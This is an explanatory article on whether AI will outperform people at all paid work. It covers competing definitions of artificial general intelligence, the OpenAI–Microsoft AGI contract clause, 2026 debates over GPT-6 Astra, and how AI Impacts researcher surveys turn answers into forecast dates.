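# Whether AI will outperform people at all economically valuable work, and what experts think about artificial general intelligence

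## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that enables computers to do things that otherwise take human intelligence, such as reading, planning or writing a program. Since the field began in the 1950s, some of its researchers have expected machines to become better than people at their work. Researchers, forecasters, economists and company leaders still disagree about whether and when that will happen. Much of the debate uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. The term has no agreed definition, so a claim that AGI is near is hard to interpret unless the speaker defines it.

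Machines have taken over human work for centuries. According to a common account, given in *AI and the Economy* (2026), earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort and complemented human thinking, while AI increasingly replaces some of the thinking. An excavator, for example, still needs a driver's judgement. If software can supply that too, it is reasonable to ask whether people will remain the better choice for any paid work.

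### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version is that AI will outperform people at most cognitive work, meaning work that requires no physical action beyond using a computer or speaking. Bookkeeping, programming, legal drafting and telephone support are examples. This version would be true even if a system beat people at four fifths of such work and failed badly at the rest.

The claim that AI will outperform people at all economically valuable work is much harder to satisfy than the same claim about most of it. AI would have to outperform people even at running a two-year project with vague aims, or at sensing that a client is hiding something, and a single lasting exception would refute the claim. The strongest version covers all paid work, including roofing, cooking and caring for the sick, for which software would also need a capable robot body.

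A person can consistently expect AI to outperform people at most cognitive work by 2030 and doubt that it will ever do so at all paid work. A high score on a programming test is evidence about cognitive work but gives almost no information about roofing. Common phrases often blur this difference. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which allows for exceptions but doesn't specify whether physical work is among them.

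### What "outperform" leaves open

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. For paid work, two of the most important conditions are how much the machine may cost and whether anyone has to be using it. Together with which humans and which tasks, these make four choices.

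**Which tasks count.** A claim that AI can do "eighty per cent of work" depends on how work is counted. Counting every task once gives a rare task the same weight as one that fills millions of working days, and counting by hours or by wages gives different answers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates working time spent on measured and codified tasks from time spent on tasks nobody measures. Tests of AI draw mainly on the measured tasks, so they can overstate how much of a job a machine covers. The list of tasks also changes. José Hernández-Orallo, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), infers from the history of AI that it will first transform work and create new tasks and occupations, some of which people will share with machines.

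The answer depends on which people AI is compared with. The average adult cannot do a tax lawyer's job at all, so beating the average adult at tax law is a low bar. The average tax lawyer is a higher bar, followed by the top tenth of tax lawyers and then the best in the world. The relevant bar depends on the purpose. A firm filling an ordinary vacancy compares a machine with the people it could hire at the wage it offers, while a laboratory trying to make a discovery may care only about the best. It also matters whether the human competitor may use AI, as many workers now do.

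**What cost is allowed.** A machine that does a job slightly better than a person at a hundred times the wage is useless to most employers. They may also have to pay someone to check its output. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats automation as a race between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. In that account, chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread widely because a person can judge them in seconds.

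The comparison also depends on reliability. Suppose an AI system gets a certain kind of job right 70 per cent of the time for $1, a person gets it right 95 per cent of the time for $51, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. On a job worth $100, the AI system returns $69 on average after costs and the person $44. On a job worth $1,000, the figures are $699 and $899. The person is the better value on jobs worth more than $200, which is the person's extra cost ($50) divided by the extra chance of success (0.25). Until the AI system is at least as reliable as the person, the better choice can therefore depend on what the job is worth, even within one kind of job. *UpBench* (2025), a test of AI on real labour-market tasks, uses similar reasoning and adds a middle range in which AI with some human help is the best value.

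**Whether feasibility is enough.** A machine may be able to do a job (feasibility) years before machines actually do it (deployment), because law, habit, customers' wishes and the cost of reorganising a firm can delay the change. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) separates the two in its instructions for scoring tasks. One score is the time AI could save if there were no barriers, and another is the time a typical employer could realistically expect to save. Two more scores cover the share of a task that AI could finish from end to end and the share on which people keep an advantage, because they do it better, the law requires a person, or the work loses its value when a machine does it. The instructions treat physical work as impossible for current AI, so the scores are not evidence about robots.

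*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tested AI on official US task lists for nine occupations and compared the results with real-world use. It found that AI was capable of more than people used it for. When people did use AI, they more often worked alongside it than handed over whole tasks.

### Tasks and occupations

A task is one piece of work, and an occupation is the bundle of tasks an employer pays one worker to do. O*NET OnLine, a public database of US occupations, lists more than two dozen tasks for a registered nurse, and they would require very different abilities from a machine.

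| A nurse's task | What a machine would need |
| --- | --- |
| Keep detailed patient records | Accurate hearing, reading and writing, and access to the hospital's systems |
| Order and interpret diagnostic tests | Medical knowledge, skill with images and figures, legal authority to order |
| Teach families about childbirth or disease prevention | Clear speech, a sense of what the listener has missed, the family's trust |
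| Supervise less-skilled staff | Knowledge of the ward, and authority that colleagues accept |
| Give medicines and watch for reactions | Hands that can manage pills, needles and a restless patient, plus constant observation |
| Prepare rooms and sterile instruments | Dexterity and movement in a cramped space, with little medical judgement |
| Examine and treat patients at disaster sites | A body that copes with rough ground, and judgement on poor information |

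The tasks in the first four rows are largely cognitive, and those in the last three are not. Software could therefore take over much of the list, but hospitals would still need nurses to run a ward. They might employ fewer nurses, each spending more of the day at the bedside, so automating tasks can reduce employment even in an occupation that no machine can fill. The tasks also depend on one another. A nurse giving a patient a pill may notice that the patient's colour is wrong and record it.

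The database also reports on working conditions. Of the nurses who answered, 57 per cent said an error would have extremely serious consequences, and 45 per cent work close enough to others to be nearly touching them. A machine doing their job would therefore need to be highly reliable and have a body suited to working close to people. Surveys of AI researchers ask about tasks and occupations separately. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

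### Simon's prediction and Nilsson's test

The strongest version of the claim is almost as old as the field. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) gives the usual date of 1965, the year Simon published *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965). Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts back to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to 1960. That would move the deadline from 1985 to 1980, but machines could not do all human work by either year.

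In the passage around that sentence, Simon predicted that machines would become able to do any work, but that comparative advantage would determine who actually did it. Under comparative advantage, each task goes to whoever is relatively better at it. A manager who types faster than the secretary still gains by leaving the typing to the secretary and managing instead. Simon therefore thought people would keep jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings, some kinds of open-ended problem-solving, and face-to-face services. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books defending the book, Simon wrote that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment.

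The famous sentence predicted what machines would be able to do, and it was wrong. Simon's forecast of how people and machines would divide the work did much better. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, the economist Richard Langlois (2002) judged that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay "hold up remarkably well".

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, proposed replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes by conversing as a human would, with an "employment test". It would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the sample of jobs in Nilsson's article, which includes financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson anticipated that colleagues might call the test far too difficult,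 and asked what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of those jobs.

Nilsson (2010) later confirmed that the test covered every kind of paid job, skilled or unskilled, and that knowing how to build the machines would be enough to pass it. The test requires only acceptable performance, which is easier to reach than outperforming people. Nilsson also reported an objection from Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two researchers who rejected human-level AI as a goal. They argued that programs already beat people in many areas, that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that the world has no shortage of humans. Part of Nilsson's answer was that employers will want machines that cost less than people, however many people there are.

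Later writers kept the idea but changed the standard. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted a version from the summary of Nilsson's article, which requires only that machines be able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. The undated article *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a trial lasting several days in which a computer must do work tasks as well as a skilled human. The whole trial takes place through a computer, so a machine could pass it without being able to do physical tasks such as washing dishes.

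### The systems and how people measure them

Most of the current argument concerns large language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, adjusting a model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this narrow exercise has broad results, because good prediction takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). An AI agent is a program that uses a model to pursue a goal. It gives the model tools such as a web browser, carries out the step the model proposes, feeds back the result, and repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. Agents matter here because most paid work is a chain of steps rather than a single answer.

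A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI systems. Some benchmarks use exams written for people. Ernest Davis, also writing for the OECD, warns that this can mislead, because those exams are meant to distinguish between people. An examiner can assume that a person who passes a law exam can also read a calendar, but cannot assume the same of a machine.

Forecasts are usually reported to the public as a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people predict 2029, 2033, 2040, 2060 and 2120, the median is 2040. The average is 2056, because the one very late answer raises it. The median doesn't show the spread, which in this example is 91 years.

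AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, it scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. None of these results involved physical work.

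### Four views

Some researchers and company leaders expect AI to match people at most cognitive work within a few years. Others think current methods lack something essential that more data and computing power will not supply. A more radical position is that human-level AI is impossible, or that the idea is too confused to be worth forecasting. Some expect people to keep doing much of the work even if AI becomes able to do it. Some of these views are compatible. For example, a person can believe both that software will soon match most office workers and that hospitals will go on hiring nurses.

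## Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Part of the disagreement between these views is about what "artificial general intelligence" means. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people who accepted the same test scores disagreed about whether it was AGI. Different people use the term to refer to a system's economic output, the breadth and level of its abilities, its results on tests modelled on human psychology, how efficiently it learns, or its generality alone.

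### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do the work of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and a few years later a group of AI researchers coined the term again. By about 2000, people were calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence". Ben Goertzel and others wanted to return to the field's original ambition and planned a book about it. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, they considered the title *Real AI* but rejected it. Shane Legg then suggested "artificial general intelligence",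 and the group adopted it in 2002. Around 2005, Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that the 1997 paper had already used the phrase, and the others confirmed this.

Goertzel told Musser that people at the time thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was a "nutcase". The group expected machines to pass the human level eventually and saw that level as an arbitrary point on the way. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when asking whether a machine is conscious.

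Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and the term spread from researchers to companies. OpenAI made it central to its charter in April 2018.

### Economic output

In the charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, separates this into three conditions: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely on its own. It doesn't need consciousness, emotions or a humanlike way of thinking. Because the definition requires only "most" economically valuable work, a system could meet it while people remained the better choice for millions of jobs.

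Rebecca Johnson, a researcher in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the economic standard in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Johnson says that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. A system could therefore gain or lose the status of AGI without changing. If nurses' pay doubled, for example, nursing would make up a larger share of the value of all work, so a machine that could not nurse could do a smaller share. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which avoids this problem but does not specify which humans, or what the AI must be smarter at.

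Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" because he finds it too close to science fiction, and prefers "powerful AI". In a 2024 essay, he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. This definition is also based on work, but it compares AI with the best people and mainly covers work that can be done through a computer.

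### Breadth and level

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, replaced the single threshold with two scales. One separates narrow systems from general ones. The other measures performance against people:

| Level | Performance required |
| --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
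| Expert | At least as good as the top 10 per cent of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1 per cent |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A chess program can be superhuman at a narrow task. The paper classes the chatbots of 2023 as general, but only at the Emerging level. To reach a higher general level, a system must meet that level's standard on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks don't count towards the level. The paper rates systems on what they could do, whether or not anyone has deployed them.

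The scheme gives a precise answer only if someone has tested a representative set of tasks, and the 2023 paper did not supply such a set. To fill this gap, a Google DeepMind team that included Legg proposed in March 2026 to compare AI with ordinary people on ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, Huxiu reports. The team also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the poorest measures. It judged that current models beat most people at mathematics and factual recall but do worse than an ordinary person at learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and reading a social situation.

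### Tests of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this with ten abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth up to 10 points, and a full score of 100 is AGI.

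On this scale, GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

Equal weights for the ten abilities are easy to understand but hard to justify. A total of 90 could mean nine points for every ability, or ten points for nine abilities and zero for long-term memory. A system without long-term memory could be excellent at answering questions but useless as an employee, since it would never learn its clients' names or remember its past mistakes. An employer would therefore learn more from the separate scores than from the total. The list also reflects how abilities vary among people, and a machine's strengths may not divide up the same way.

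### Learning efficiency

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a program skilled by giving it enough training data. If one program learned a new board game in ten practice games and another needed ten million to play equally well, a test of skill would score them the same, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

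Chollet's formal measure averages over a range of tasks. A system scores higher the more skill it reaches and the more the task differs from what it has met before. It scores lower the more built-in knowledge and experience it needed. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, uses this idea in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* to define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can".

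How efficiently a model seems to learn depends on whether its training counts as experience. A model may need only a few moves to understand a new puzzle after training on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, counts the training. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better.

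Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, also treats intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources. In a 2025 overview of the field, Bennett describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". Such a system would have to decide for itself which questions are worth investigating, plan experiments and learn from the results.

### Generality alone

The least demanding definition doesn't require any particular level of performance. In the 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued that the large language models of the time qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, the early language models were general because they could do an open-ended range of things, even if they were mediocre at them, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at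 only one thing.

The argument depends on language being a special skill. Musser points out that language is a separate faculty in people, since some patients with brain damage lose their language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't cleanly separate language from reasoning, so there is no fixed limit on what a user can ask of a model that has mastered language. Even if this is right, a system can be general in this sense and still be worse than a trainee at every job in the economy.

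### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, one of these definitions had legal force. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Willison (2026) traced the wording of the arrangement from that announcement to its end. Microsoft could profit from everything that came before AGI, but if OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology that followed. This limit came from the charter's promise that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

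The 2019 contract later became public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defines AGI in nearly the same words as the charter. Billions of dollars would have depended on this definition, but it is hard to see how a court would have applied it. Someone would have had to divide the economy into pieces of work, choose which people to compare AI with, and decide what counted as "most".

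A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, reported that AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to the company's earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI did not at the time expect its first annual profit until 2029. The evidence for the threshold is this reporting, as the companies' announcements of October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026 don't mention it. The threshold would be a poor measure of intelligence, because a company could make $100 billion from a narrow product, and a system able to do every job might earn little if several competitors sold one just as good.

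The next change does appear in the companies' own words. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
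- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's licence for models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Declaring AGI would therefore no longer have ended Microsoft's access to new models, but OpenAI still stood to gain financially from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, The Decoder reported.

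In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later, they had replaced the AGI trigger with dates. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not use the term AGI. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it had been removed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

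### GPT-6 Astra

At a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", said it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun, and ended by welcoming the reporters to it (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, but by September 2026 it had no contractual effect.

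Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived and credited 100,000 Nvidia chips. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, according to Fortune (2026). Huang had already declared once that year that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot.

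OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how close the company was to AGI. About a week before the launch, Altman told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system that could be called AGI by the end of 2026. At around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80 per cent of the way there. Huxiu counted three answers from OpenAI within ten days. Altman also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

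Outside the company, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that it would be amazing if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Johnson thought the public evidence could not support the claim, because there was no stable definition to judge it against. Marcus wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

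Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* disagreed with both Marcus and Huang. Marcus had helped to write the Hendrycks definition, but he answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries, and AGI Society notes that success at eight of the ten would count as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's analysts object that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Their objection is reasonable, since most educated adults would fail those tasks. Marcus was still right that Huang had named no standard.

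The table compares Astra with each definition. The verdicts on ARC Prize's definition and on generality are based on what proponents of those definitions have said. The other verdicts are based on a comparison of the stated requirement with the published evidence.

| Definition | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Is it AGI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most economically valuable work | 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks) and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench (office processes); no evidence on manual work | Not shown |
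| The reported Microsoft threshold: able to generate about $100 billion in profits | In late 2024 OpenAI expected no annual profit before 2029 | Not shown |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Far stronger than the 2023 chatbots that already counted as Emerging, but uneven | Yes at the Emerging level; Competent is arguable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's full range of abilities | Very strong at mathematics; learning from experience is a known weakness of current models | Not shown |
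| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Needed fewer moves than the median person on most levels of one set of puzzles | ARC Prize does not claim so |
| Bennett: an artificial scientist | Formalised and checked a major proof that a stronger internal model had found | Not shown |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: generality alone | Takes on open-ended requests in many fields | Yes, as were the models of 2023 |

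Astra clearly meets only the least demanding definitions. The "not shown" verdicts have different causes. For the charter, the cause is that the scores don't compare Astra with workers. 吴 reads them as a sign that Astra excels where rules are clear and answers can be checked, and often fails when a process is long and its goal vague. That may well be right, but judging Astra's 59.3 per cent on a hard professional test requires knowing what the typical professional scores. It would beat most people if that score were 40, but would be poor if it were 90.

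Under Bennett's definition, the problem with calling Astra AGI is that another model discovered the Navier–Stokes proof. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with abilities that several systems showed together. A critic can fairly refuse to call Astra AGI and still conclude that OpenAI is close to having an artificial scientist.

Whether an AI system qualifies as AGI under the psychometric definition could depend on what counts as memory. Many AI agents write notes and read them later, although the underlying model has learned nothing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman treats this difference as a technical detail and says what matters is whether the whole system learns and adapts as a user would expect. Hendrycks and colleagues see such workarounds as hiding a missing ability. For an employer, Brockman's test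 seems better as long as the notes work, because an agent with good notes can do a job that needs a good memory unless the job depends on something that wasn't written down.

In part of the public dispute, Walsh and Brockman were addressing different claims, and both could be right. Walsh was asking whether Astra matches every human cognitive ability, a claim that a single simple failure would refute. Brockman expected only that Astra, or the model just before or after it, would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

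### Whether the concept is empty

The same machine can count as artificial general intelligence under one definition, fail under another and be unclear under a third, which suggests that the term may have no content. The behaviour of OpenAI and Microsoft supports this view. They had the lawyers, money and incentive to define the term precisely, but they reportedly tried a profit figure, then handed the question to a panel, and finally took it out of their deal. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make a similar complaint about the term "AI".

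The term "artificial general intelligence" does have meaning, since every definition in the table except the profit threshold excludes a chess program, a calculator and a satnav. For most of the definitions, the right tests would also show fairly clearly whether a system qualifies. People disagree about which definition to use, but that is a smaller problem than the term having no meaning.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, offers another explanation of why the term has become harder to use, which is that a vague destination seems precise until one gets close to it. Someone driving to London from Scotland can follow the signs for hundreds of miles without asking where London begins. Near the edge, the city could be said to begin at the orbital motorway, the administrative boundary or the first red bus, but London still exists and the driver has been getting closer to it.

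In 2019, when AGI seemed remote, one sentence from a charter was enough to define it in a contract. The parties changed the test as AI systems improved, and dropped it a few months before OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era had begun. They may also have had ordinary commercial reasons for these changes. Brockman told Stratechery that people at OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that it "hasn't played out like that at all". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to identify the turning point afterwards, according to 吴.

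Irving's analogy explains vagueness within a single idea, such as how many professional tasks a system must do well before it is Competent. It is less helpful where people use one name for different ideas. A machine could do most paid work after enormous amounts of training and still learn new skills far less efficiently than a child. It would meet the charter's definition but not Chollet's, and further progress of the same kind might never change that.

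Disagreement over the definition of AGI doesn't show how close it is. Huxiu argues that the dispute proves AGI has not arrived, since a machine that had truly reached it would end the argument. That holds only for the most demanding definitions. A machine that beat everyone at everything would convince nearly all the critics, but if a machine had only just met the charter's standard of "most" work, they could still point to plenty of human strengths. Nor does confusion over the word show that AGI is near, because people with chips or models to sell can create confusion however far away it is.

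## What AI researchers forecast in surveys

A survey can avoid much of the dispute over the term "artificial general intelligence" by describing a milestone and asking researchers when they expect it. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this four times in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it sends to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The survey's two main milestones are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

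AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates the answers to December 2024, before the release of GPT-5, and notes that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. AI Impacts' summary of the 2024 round gives no years for HLMI or FAOL, so the newest forecasts in the table are from 2023.

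| Round | Respondents | Whom AI Impacts invited | HLMI: 10% chance | HLMI: 50% chance | FAOL: 10% chance | FAOL: 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | Authors at two conferences | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Every author it could contact from five conferences and a journal | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
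| 2024 | 1,580 | Authors at top AI venues | – | – | – | – |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI hardly changed, while the date for FAOL moved later. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the 50 per cent year moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that interval. AI Impacts also invited a wider group in 2023, which could by itself have changed the result, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that respondents from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the rest.

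Most respondents saw only some of the questions. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). The FAOL forecast from the 2016 survey is based on 97 responses.

### How the answers become a date

The figure "50 per cent by 2047" is the product of three steps, and it does not mean that half of the researchers expected HLMI by 2047.

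AI Impacts randomly splits respondents into two halves. It asks one half how many years it will take for the milestone to become 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is to arrive within each of three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplies three pairs of a year and a probability.

The next step is to draw a smooth curve through or near each person's three points, so that the curve gives a probability for every year. Finally, AI Impacts averages the heights of all the curves at each year. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone will arrive by year t, and there are n respondents, the combined forecast is

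F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 10, 45 and 95 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so the headline would be 2047, although only one of the three thinks HLMI is more likely than not by then.

Averaging the years instead would give absurd results because some respondents wrote "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. When it asked for the number of years until a 50 per cent chance of FAOL, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

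The way the question is asked has a large effect on the answers. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50 per cent point for HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given periods and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The same thing happened with individual occupations. The median respondent asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 said 50 per cent, but about 85 per cent of those asked when the chance would reach 50 per cent named 2043 or earlier. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The 2047 date is therefore a compromise between two quite different sets of answers to what is logically the same question.

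The second step matters much less. AI Impacts used a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which usually can't pass through three points exactly. Some fits were bad. One respondent gave a milestone a 90 per cent chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 per cent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, refitted the 2023 answers with more flexible curves that match all three points. The combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

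Adamczewski also made two changes that did matter. One was to use the median of the curves at each year instead of the mean. The other was to pool the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, on the grounds that the two questions are about nearly the same thing.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI alone, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
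| FAOL alone, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling accounts for nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073, since the mean and the median give similar 50 per cent years when each question is analysed separately. Switching to the median mainly changes the earliest and latest parts of the forecast. A minority of respondents who expect FAOL very soon raise the mean in the early years, and a minority who think it may never happen lower the mean for centuries, so it does not reach 80 per cent until 2843. The median is unaffected by how extreme these minorities are.

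The 2073 figure is too uncertain to treat as the corrected forecast. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, chose it partly for a convenient mathematical property, and has only moderate confidence in pooling the questions. The reanalysis shows that a defensible choice made after the survey closed can shift the headline forecast by 26 years, twice as much as the widely reported change between 2022 and 2023.

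### How far individual researchers disagree

Individual forecasts also varied enormously around the averages. The next table shows some of the 2023 answers before curve-fitting. Fifteen per cent of respondents answered at or below the "low" figure, and 15 per cent answered at or above the "high" figure.

| Question | Low | Median | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
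| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

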